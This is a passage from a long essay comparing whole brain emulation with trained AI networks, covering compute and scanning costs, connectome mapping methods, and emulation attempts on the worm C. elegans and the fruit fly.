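He was confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain can do only about 100 steps in a row in the time it takes to recognise something, and it compensates by doing many things at once. A computer can do billions of steps in a row. It can also imitate parallel work by doing one step after another, whereas a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a long sequence of steps. This is a good argument that a human-level mind could run on less computing power than a brain has, but it doesn't show how much less anyone will manage to use.

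Alexander, who had thought Hanson had the order backwards, reviewed the dispute in his 2026 essay. He found that Cotra had been right about the most surprising part, that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs and at a fairly steady rate. Her date looked far too late, mainly because she had underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She and a later forecaster expected the computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that means growth of 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. Yudkowsky was right that her date was too late, but he had also expected a new method to replace the existing one and make her calculation irrelevant, and none had by the time Alexander wrote.

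The brain estimates mattered less than either side had supposed. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one would hardly have changed the forecast. This somewhat supports using the brain as a rough guide, but it could also be luck.

Better algorithms also help trained networks more than they help emulations. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet with 1/44 of its training compute, because they were free to change anything about the network. Emulation developers can make their software more efficient, but they can't replace the brain's method with a better one, because the result would no longer be an emulation.

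### The cost of running each

A language model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, a multiplication and an addition. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. Most companies don't publish the figure for their best models, but between 10^11 and 10^12 is a reasonable range to assume. At 100 tokens a second, the model needs:

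2 operations × 10^11 to 10^12 active parameters × 100 tokens a second = 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s

Estimates put the computing needed to run a human brain emulation in real time, with fairly simple neurons, at around 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. On these figures, the emulation needs 5,000 to 500,000 times as much computing.

The gap could be much smaller if the emulation updated its synapses only when spikes arrived, which might reduce the computation by a factor of about a thousand. It would still need far more memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with several trillion parameters in total would fit in 10 terabytes, while the estimates for an emulation start at about 1,000.

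The trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for about $50 an hour and can serve many users at once. At the same rates, the 20,000 GPUs in Schons's estimate for a single emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. Wherever a trained network can do the job, an upload would now cost far more, which removes the basis for Hanson's economy of copied workers.

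But the comparison doesn't show that the two would be equally capable. A hundred tokens a second is roughly 30 times as fast as a person talks, but a model may produce thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers, and a hard task may need many copies working together. The comparison also doesn't show that 10^14 FLOP/s is enough for intelligence, since a network can do many human tasks well without matching everything a brain does.

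It also leaves out the computation needed to train the network. Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI lists, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to run an emulation for about 19 months at 10^19 FLOP/s. However, a company only has to train a network once and can then run as many copies as it likes. Emulations could also be copied, but making the first would require scanning a human brain and finding out how to turn the scan into a working model.

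### Paying for partial progress

An AI company can sell a network that does only part of a job. GPT-3 made frequent mistakes, but OpenAI began selling access to it in 2020. A program that suggests a programmer's next few lines of code is useful even if the programmer rejects half of its suggestions. The income helps pay for a larger network, which can do more jobs. A partial human connectome, by contrast, can't do any of a person's work, and neither can a complete one until somebody turns it into a model.

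Partial emulations might have other buyers. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that doctors could use them to test treatments, and Schons hopes that researchers could run some experiments on a model before trying them on animals or people. But a drug company would need evidence that the model responded as a real brain does, and researchers can't yet provide that for any mammal. AI companies were the most obvious commercial customers, but they already had a working method in trained networks.

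Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping areas. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and projected $9 billion for 2025. The whole ten-year Human Brain Project cost far less than one year of that spending. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and cost $35 billion.

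These incentives better explain why the gap kept widening than how it began. AlexNet needed two gaming graphics cards, and the large investments came after it succeeded. Emulation researchers had no equivalent result to show investors, and a few more graphics cards would not have given them one.

Belkin concludes that there is unlikely ever to be economic demand for the abilities of simulated human brains. He writes that using one to write computer code would make no more sense than using a human brain for long division. His argument is persuasive for ordinary office work, but it doesn't apply to people who want an upload for its own sake, perhaps in the hope of surviving death, or to scientists who want to study the brain.

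### Networks trained on brain recordings

Neuroscientists now model the brain with trained networks, the method that overtook emulation. They record a brain's activity and train a network to predict it, instead of measuring every connection. Stanford (2025) announced a "digital twin" of the part of the mouse brain that handles vision, trained on recordings from mice watching film clips. It could predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos and images. The same group is training transformers with about a billion parameters on neural activity and what the animal sees and does, according to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*.

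In November 2026 Stanford announced a similar project for people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 volunteers over five years, or about 140 hours from each. Private donors are paying for it, and Stanford would not say how much. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the first of ten rounds of recording, in which volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team will use powerful MRI scanners to locate brain activity, and sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields to track how that activity changes.

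According to The Transmitter, other groups that have released or started building such models in 2026 include Meta and Neuralink, and several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in them. The teams hope that brain models, like language models, will keep improving with more data. The neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains it, and whether an explanation would have to include the body.

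These models are simulations, not emulations, however well they predict, but they may still help researchers choose which experiments to do. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, trained a transformer on MRI recordings of people looking at pictures, then altered the activity it predicted for one brain region and calculated how the others would respond. The results matched the correlations between regions in real recordings better than those of a simpler statistical model. But the people recorded were only looking at pictures, so testing the predicted responses would require altering activity in a real brain and observing the effect.

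## Brain scanning since 2008 and the cost of a human brain

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap, the worm *C. elegans* was the only animal with a complete wiring diagram. By December 2026 neuroscientists had mapped every neuron in the brains of adult fruit flies and had imaged about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex, but nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the volume of a mouse brain at about 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain at 1.2 million, or 2,400 times as much.

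### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Technicians fix a brain by pumping preservatives through the blood vessels as the animal dies, and usually stain it with the heavy metal osmium. Zanichelli and colleagues report that samples about a millimetre thick routinely give good results. A whole brain is harder, and *The mind of a mouse*, a 2020 proposal for mapping an entire mouse brain, listed staining it evenly and slicing it without losing tissue among the problems still to solve.

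A diamond knife can cut brain tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, while an ion beam can shave 5 to 20 nanometres at a time off the face of a block. If a knife could cut right across a human brain 167 millimetres long, it would make 5.6 million sections at 30 nanometres each. Because no knife can do this, technicians would first have to divide the brain into blocks, which would produce many more sections. Losing a section interrupts every axon that passes through it.

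The fastest electron microscopes in use split their beam into 91, and each beam scans its own small patch. They can record 3.6 billion image points a second, but stops for maintenance and sample changes bring the average down to between 100 and 200 million. With points 10 nanometres on a side, a mouse brain contains 5 × 10^17 of them:

5 × 10^17 points ÷ 2 × 10^8 points a second = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 80 years

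Twenty microscopes could therefore finish in four years. Each costs between $500,000 and $10 million to buy, and about the same again to maintain for three to five years. The 2008 roadmap expressed hope that microscopes would record a billion points a second within ten years, but actual microscopes record 100 to 200 million.

Eighty microscope-years is optimistic. A project led by the Allen Institute plans to use two of these microscopes over five years to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years.

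At two bytes a point, the images of a mouse brain would take up an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Using points 25 nanometres on a side would reduce this to 64,000 terabytes, but the thinnest axons would then be only two points wide. Compression is safer, since one program shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace.

Misaligned images are a leading cause of tracing errors, and the best alignment programs have reduced misalignment to 0.06 percent of image pairs. A millimetre-long axon that crosses 50,000 images would still pass through about 30 misaligned pairs, though not all of them would break the trace.

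People used to trace neurons by hand, which took about 11 hours per neuron in one early fly project. Convolutional networks now do most of the tracing. Their mistakes are splits, which break one neuron into pieces, and merges, which join two neurons together.

The last step is proofreading, which according to Schons takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron with many branches.

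### The largest maps

| Map | Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cortex (H01), 2024 | 1.05 mm³ | about 16,000 | 150 million | 104 cells in the first release |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS), 2025 | 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | 523 million | about 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| Female fly brain (FlyWire), 2024 | whole brain, under 0.1 mm³ | about 140,000 | about 50 million | complete, 33 person-years |
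| Male fly nervous system, 2026 | whole brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 125 million connections | complete, 44 person-years |

The human fragment, about a millionth of a brain, came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. Its images take up 1.4 petabytes, and experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected. For MICrONS, an American consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the live mouse, then imaged the same tissue, which produced over a petabyte of data. The activity recordings make the dataset more useful for emulation than a wiring diagram alone, although nearly all of its axons still need proofreading.

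The fly maps are smaller in volume but finished. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images for FlyWire (The Transmitter, *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026), and 287 researchers from more than 76 laboratories proofread the map with public volunteers (UKRI, *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*). Other researchers have since built working models based on the map.

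The male map adds the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It appeared as a preprint in October 2025, already fully proofread according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025). *Cell* published the final version, Berg, Beckett and colleagues' *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, on 3 September 2026. It is the largest complete brain map to date by neuron count. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map overall, but the mouse and human fragments contain far more tissue. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes another 2026 map, by a group at Harvard and its collaborators, that also links a fly's brain to its nerve cord.

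The figure of 44 person-years for the male fly comes from MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 32 minutes per neuron, compared with 28 minutes for FlyWire's 33 person-years. Both are close to Schons's estimate. Proofreading was no faster per neuron for the male fly than for FlyWire, though the tissue and the amount of annotation differed.

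### The price of a neuron

Schons puts the cost of the first worm connectome at about $16,500 per neuron, or $5 million for all 302. Faster microscopes and automatic tracing have brought the cost down to about $100 per neuron in recent projects on small animals such as flies and larval fish. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues explain such a figure by noting that 40 hours of work at $10 an hour costs $400, and a company that provides the service may charge $500 to $1,000.

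Multiplying these prices by the number of neurons in each brain gives:

| Price per neuron | Where it comes from | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | first worm map | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | proofreading in rodents | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | flies and larval fish | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | Schons's target for a mouse | $700 million | $860 billion |
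| $0.01 | Schons's target for a human | $700,000 | $860 million |

Schons set the cost targets for a map by assuming a total project budget of $1 billion, roughly the sum originally planned for the Human Brain Project. That budget allows 1.2 cents for each of 86 billion neurons. At $10 an hour, a cent pays for less than four seconds of proofreading. The money also has to cover slicing and imaging each neuron's share of the tissue and storing about 28 gigabytes of raw images per neuron.

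Prices per neuron are a rough guide because neurons vary widely in size. The $1,000 figure is for cortical cells with long, fine axons. But about 52 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, and 69 billion of a human's 86 billion, are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny. The $86 trillion in the table is therefore probably too high, though nobody has proofread enough of a mammal's cerebellum to say by how much.

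### The estimates for a mouse

The Wellcome Trust's 2023 report is the most detailed public estimate for a whole mouse brain. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, breaks the cost down by step:

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | $200–300 million |
| Aligning and tracing | 2 years | $800 million |
| Proofreading | 7 to 15 years | $7–21 billion |

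The imaging estimate is based on 20 electron microscopes running continuously, which would produce about 500 petabytes of data. Schons puts the total time at up to 17 years, while Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* summarises the estimate as about 15 years and $10 billion.

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* says that proofreading might take 100,000 person-years with existing technology. Its cost estimate works out to between $70,000 and $210,000 per person-year. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced workers, the same labour would cost about $2 billion. Lower wages could therefore cut the bill several-fold without new technology, but the project would still have to recruit and train thousands of proofreaders. Wellcome recommended aiming for a complete mouse map in 10 to 15 years.

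Three years later, Schons wrote that new methods had made a mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million. Later in the essay, he estimated that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions, and that only later ones would cost tens of millions. The lower figure is close to a December 2024 prediction by Payne, who works at E11 Bio, a non-profit developing one of these methods. Payne expected a mouse connectome within five years and costs at least 100 times lower.

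The savings Payne lists can bring the total to around $100 million. Replacing electron microscopes with light microscopes would cut imaging costs tenfold, to about $30 million. More efficient software would cut the $800 million for tracing by a factor of 10 to 100, to between $8 million and $80 million. That leaves almost nothing for proofreading, so the claim depends on removing proofreading, which accounts for 86 to 95 percent of Wellcome's total.

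### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can image it, without electron beams. A technician soaks a thin slice of fixed brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout it and attach its proteins to the gel. Other chemicals then loosen the proteins from one another. The gel swells in water and pulls the proteins apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, far enough for the light microscope to distinguish them.

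In 2025 a method called LICONN used this to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex. Its developers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours on a standard microscope, and their tracing was about as accurate as tracing from electron microscopy. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain. This is several times slower than the best electron microscopes, but the equipment is much cheaper.

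One faster light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million points a second, 56 times LICONN's rate, and costs $175,000 to $250,000. It has imaged whole mouse brains in a day, but at a resolution far too coarse to trace every axon. If someone could run LICONN's samples at that speed, which nobody has yet done, a mouse brain would take less than seven microscope-years. Expanding tissue 16-fold in each direction also increases its volume about 4,000 times, so half a cubic centimetre of mouse brain would become two litres of delicate gel.

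### Labelling neurons and checking them automatically

E11 Bio's PRISM method makes neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers inject a mouse with viruses carrying genes for 18 harmless marker proteins. Each neuron takes up a random selection of these genes and fills with the corresponding proteins. After the mouse dies, technicians expand the tissue and stain for the proteins a few at a time. Since each protein can be present or absent, a neuron can have any of 2^18, or 262,144, combinations.

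A cell's combination serves as a barcode. If an axon disappears at a damaged section, software can search for the same barcode on the other side, even hundreds of micrometres away. In a trial on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour.

With 70 million neurons, hundreds would share each barcode on average, but this matters only where two neurons with the same barcode lie close together. Getting the genes into every cell is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches 5 to 20 percent of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream. Neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so scanning a human brain after death would require altering it while the person was still living.

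PATHFINDER, which Google researchers released in 2025, needs no barcodes. It first divides the image into fragments and finds many possible ways to join them. A second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then scores each result on how much it looks like a real neuron. Two axons joined at an odd angle, for example, would score badly. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many axon errors as earlier software and made proofreading up to 84 times faster.

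Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take:

5 × 10^11 cubic micrometres ÷ 67,200 per hour ≈ 7.4 million hours ≈ 3,700 person-years

This would cut Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years by a factor of 27. The work would cost $74 million at $10 an hour, but $260 million to $780 million at the wages Wellcome's estimate implies. With software this good, a mouse map could plausibly cost several hundred million dollars. Bringing the total down to $100 million would require either cheap labour or another large improvement.

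### The mouse projects in late 2026

No project had begun imaging a complete mouse brain at synaptic resolution by December 2026, as far as public announcements show. The National Institutes of Health started the main American programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. The programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

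One of the 11, a $33 million project led by Harvard, aims to map 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus, which would produce about 25 petabytes of data. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have disrupted its funding in early 2025, though Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work was apparently continuing. Google Research, one of the partners, still listed mice among its current subjects in September 2026.

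E11 Bio planned to increase the volume it could map about tenfold each year. A whole mouse brain is 50,000 times the volume mapped in the company's trial, so reaching one would take nearly five years at that rate.

Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) say in *ConnectomeBench2* that proofreading remains the slowest step. They released 716,485 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, fish and fly tissue so that other groups could train software to proofread. Each finished map adds to such training data, which is a good reason to expect further improvement.

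The Transmitter reports that Bock, whose images made FlyWire possible, does not intend to look for another "Mount Everest" to map. Bock will use the $19 million to run smaller comparative projects for biologists who lack access to the technology. This may well produce more useful biology per dollar than one enormous map, but it won't bring a map of a whole mammalian brain much closer.

### Scaling up to a human brain

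Imaging time grows with volume. Starting from the optimistic figure for a mouse:

80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

Imaging a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 of the 91-beam electron microscopes, and only a handful of institutions own more than one or two comparable machines. Wellcome's imaging budget for a mouse, scaled up 2,400 times for a human brain, comes to between $480 billion and $720 billion, or $6 to $8 per neuron. Imaging alone would cost hundreds of times more than the one cent per neuron available for a billion-dollar map.

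Light microscopes look more promising. LICONN would need about 890,000 microscope-years at its demonstrated speed, but only 16,000 at ExA-SPIM's speed. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, 16,000 microscopes would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion and could finish in a year. They would have to image about 5 cubic metres of gel, the volume to which a 1.2-litre human brain would expand. The estimate excludes the laboratories and staff needed to slice, expand and stain the tissue.

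Proofreading would still be far too expensive. At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a human brain would take 18 billion hours, or 9 million person-years. Even at $10 an hour, that would cost $180 billion, about $2 per neuron. Software would have to do almost all of the remaining checking before a human map could cost close to $1 billion.

Schons assumes that it will, and estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. These figures come from multiplying the costs for a mouse by 1,000. Using the ratio of brain volumes instead would more than double them.

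Storing the images of a human brain is probably feasible if they are compressed. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the raw images would take up about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes), or around 15 percent of the digital storage that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the world had in 2025. Compressing them 128-fold would reduce this to about 19 exabytes, which the largest technology companies could probably hold. The images would have to be compressed as they arrived, because storing them raw would be too expensive. Payne notes that storing the raw images of even one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion.

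X-rays can scan a human brain much faster. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of laboratories in Asia and the Pacific, has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, at which a human brain would take a little over two years. Its image points are 300 nanometres wide, so the map would show where cells are and where large bundles of axons run, but not which neurons form synapses with each other.

### What electron microscopes cannot see

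Electron microscope images show membranes and dense clumps of protein in shades of grey, but they reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that a model has to include. Gap junctions, where current passes directly between two cells, are also easy to miss because the gap is only about 2 nanometres wide.

The chemical state of the brain is even harder to recover, because levels of dopamine, hormones and small proteins called neuropeptides change from moment to moment. Researchers have identified between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, though not all of them carry signals.

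Expansion microscopy can recover some of the missing information, because antibodies can reach the separated proteins and mark them with dyes. LICONN's developers labelled excitatory synapses, inhibitory synapses and gap junctions in the same tissue they traced. Another group located more than 20 proteins in one sample. Each round of staining has to be imaged separately, so imaging five rounds would take roughly five times as long as imaging one.

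LICONN's developers trained a network to predict where certain synaptic proteins were from the shape of the tissue alone, and it was accurate on samples not used in training. If this works for many more proteins, researchers could stain a small part of a brain and infer where the proteins are in the rest, which may be cheaper than staining all of it. But this can only work for properties that leave some visible trace in the structure.

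A team that scanned a human brain and later found that the scan had missed an essential receptor might have to start again with another brain. Sections stored on tape or silicon wafers can be restained to some extent, but a microscope that shaves a block of tissue destroys each layer.

### Why nobody can scan a living brain this way

Every method with enough resolution would kill a living brain. Electron microscopes need a vacuum, and expansion microscopy pulls the cell's molecules apart. X-rays penetrate deeper, and in 2023 a group used them to resolve individual synapses, but the radiation is so intense that the researchers had to cool the tissue to very low temperatures and embed it in a special resin.

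Gentler methods have limits that better engineering can only partly overcome. Light microscopes can pick out single cells to a depth of about a millimetre in a mouse's brain. Within that depth, researchers have recorded the activity of about a million neurons at once, twice a second, but these recordings don't show how the neurons connect.

Kurzweil expected MRI to map a living brain in full. An MRI scanner detects a faint signal from hydrogen, mostly in water, and the signal from each image point shrinks with its volume. A cube one millimetre on a side holds about 10^14 times as much water as one 20 nanometres on a side. Stronger magnets and longer scans improve the signal, but by far less than that factor.

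Electrodes can detect single spikes deep in the brain, but only from nearby neurons. During human surgery, one probe has recorded about 100 neurons at a time for 10 to 20 minutes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and can stay in place for years. Putting an electrode near each of 86 billion neurons would destroy much of the tissue between them.

That leaves the tiny medical devices that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned. Nobody knows how to build a device that could find its way through living tissue, track its position to within a few nanometres and measure synapses without damaging them. Sending out the results may be possible, since Merkle's stick-figure map of 10^17 bits would take a year to transmit at about 3 billion bits a second, which a good office network can handle.

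## Emulating a worm and a fly, 1986 to 2026

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986 and one of the adult fruit fly's whole brain since 2024, so these two animals show how far a finished map goes toward an emulation. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Several groups have since built models of the worm and the fly that crawl, feed or groom realistically, but each reproduces only a small part of what the animal does.

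### The worm's wiring

Biologists took 15 years to map the worm's 302 neurons. A computer with 64 kilobytes of memory was too weak, so they printed their electron microscope images and traced the cells through them with coloured pens. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the 1986 map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions.

No single worm had exactly this wiring, because the map combined pieces of five animals of different ages and both sexes. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the map also had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, and that some earlier attempts at a complete diagram had filled it by assuming a few neurons were typical of the rest. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms and found that some synapses differ even between genetically identical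 animals.

The worm's neurons are also unusual in that only a few seem to fire spikes, while most pass on voltages that rise and fall smoothly. A modeller therefore can't rely on the standard equations for spiking neurons, and the wiring diagram doesn't show what to use instead.

### OpenWorm

In 2011 a group of volunteers started OpenWorm to build the first detailed biophysical simulation of the worm. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a project with more than 90 contributors in 16 countries and no central source of funding. The volunteers wanted to start with the ion channels in each cell and build up to neurons, muscles and a body, so that the worm's behaviour would emerge from its biology.

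One program, c302, simulates the nervous system and calculates how strongly each muscle should contract. Another, Sibernetic, turns the contractions into forces on a soft body in fluid or gel. By 2018 the simulated nervous system could move the body, but the team set the activity of the first neurons in the chain by hand. No information travelled back from the body, so the worm could not sense anything it touched.

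Sarma and colleagues wrote that the level of detail was still "inadequate for biological research". They had electrical measurements for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels and had to estimate the others from similar channels in other species. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that OpenWorm could show basic crawling but still could not follow a smell, seek a preferred temperature or learn, all of which a real worm can do.

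Critics of emulation often point out that nobody has a working digital worm. OpenWorm's slow progress is only weak evidence that one is impossible, since the project had little money and few measurements. But it does show that a complete wiring diagram, available for decades, was not enough to build one.

### Why recordings miss half the neurons

The missing settings would be easier to estimate if researchers could record every neuron in a worm at once. They can breed worms whose neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. According to Schons, the best recordings capture about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that can crawl. The second figure may be too low, because Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study that followed about 150 neurons, about half the worm's total, in the heads of freely moving worms.

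Roughly half of the worm's neurons are in its head, and the rest are spread along the body, where a microscope aimed at the head can't see them. A crawling worm is also hard to film because its head is only 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, while its body bends into loops and waves that no current software can follow. The study of 150 neurons took fewer than two images a second, for 16 minutes per worm. Electrodes are much faster, but they can record only one or a few cells at a time, and only in a worm that has been immobilised and cut open.

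Some researchers build simulations rather than emulations, training networks on existing recordings of neural activity without modeling the cells' biology. One group pooled data from 284 worms and predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead.

### The same wiring with different settings

A small example shows why a wiring diagram does not determine behaviour. Suppose a sensory neuron S connects to a motor neuron M directly, and also indirectly through a neuron A. Each neuron's firing rate is the sum of its inputs, multiplied by the strengths of the connections, and cannot fall below zero:

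A = S × (strength of S to A)

M = S × (strength of S to M) + A × (strength of A to M)

A positive strength excites the next neuron and a negative one inhibits it. Let S fire 10 times a second and let the strength of S to A be 1, so that A also fires 10 times a second. The other two strengths can vary:

| Circuit | S to M | A to M | Firing rate of M | Firing rate of M if A is silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
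| 1 | +1 | +1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | +2 | −1 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 10 | 5 |

Circuits 1 and 2 differ only in the sign of one connection, but a touch makes the first animal move and has no effect on the second. In circuits 3 and 4, by contrast, M fires at the same rate as S, however fast S fires, so an experimenter could not tell the circuits apart even with a perfect recording of all three neurons. Silencing A would reveal the difference at once.

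Real synapses can be just as ambiguous. The worm neurons AFD and AIY have the molecular machinery for an inhibitory connection through the neurotransmitter glutamate. Yet AFD excites AIY because it also releases excitatory neuropeptides.

### How signals spread through a worm

Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton measured how signals spread through the worm's head and compared the results with what the wiring predicts (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). The worms they used had neurons that respond to a beam of light and glow when active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others for a response. They could not test any one worm long enough to cover every pair of neurons, so they combined the results from 113 animals.

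The resulting atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, or 6 percent, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Directly connected pairs were more likely to show this effect, but many did not, and some pairs with no strong connection showed a large effect.

Because signals can also take indirect routes, Randi and colleagues built a model of the whole network, taking connection strengths from the wiring diagram and signs from the genes active in each cell. They then stimulated the model's neurons in the same way. The model was slightly informative, since pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but it predicted the size of each response so poorly that guessing the average every time would have been more accurate.

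They then had a computer choose the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor, so wrong strengths and signs were not the only problem, at least with the simple neuron model they used.

Some of the missing signals travel outside the synapses. Neurons can release chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that could hardly release neuropeptides, and the wiring predicted those worms' responses somewhat better. They also found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way. Some of the signals arrived in less than a second, though biologists had mostly thought neuropeptides were slow.

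The experiment had limits. The worms were held still, and even when free, their extra genes slowed them to an average of no more than a fifth of a normal worm's speed. The model may also have used the wrong equations for the cells. But one neuron, RID, strongly affected three types of cell to which it has no direct connection, and this result doesn't depend on any model.

### BAAIWorm

The most lifelike worm model so far, BAAIWorm (2024), combines a detailed nervous system with a simulated body that can sense its surroundings. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* describes multi-compartment models of 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement. The team gave these neurons realistic shapes, ion channels and connections, but found that the network's activity was still unrealistic.

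The team therefore adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections by computer. The simulated worm crawls towards food-like chemicals in a realistic zigzag and, unlike OpenWorm's, responds to what it senses.

BAAIWorm shows that the worm's wiring can produce this behaviour with suitable settings, but not that a real worm uses those settings. Other settings might produce the same behaviour, just as nobody could tell circuits 3 and 4 apart by watching them. The model also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, well short of the 90 percent that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole brain emulation.

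The atlas now gives modellers a stricter test than realistic crawling. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a smaller model of the neurons that switch the worm between forward and backward movement. Its developers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map they could compare directly with the atlas.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

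Results for the fly were more encouraging. Before the complete map made it unnecessary, modellers had to guess much of the fly's wiring. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, for example, covers 20,089 neurons, using connections that software had predicted from images of separate cells.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons, nearly the whole brain. They used the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations for every cell. The effect of one neuron on another was simply:

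number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory)

The synapse counts came from the map. The sign of each connection depended on which neurotransmitter the neuron releases, which software predicted from the electron microscope images. Values such as the firing threshold came from earlier studies of flies. The team could adjust only one number in the model, the 0.275 millivolts.

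Shiu and colleagues mainly tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps it extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

In the largest experiment, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the flies extended their proboscises. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Most types had no effect, however, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87 percent of them. Stronger evidence for the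 model is that it found 10 of the 14 types that worked, with one false alarm.

The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons, which respond to low levels of salt, would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food, but experiments confirmed both predictions. The model also identified the main neurons that make a fly clean its antennae, given only the sensory neurons at one end of the circuit and the neurons that trigger grooming at the other.

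Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions across all their experiments, and 91 percent agreed with the results. Without the experiment on 106 types, 84 percent agreed.

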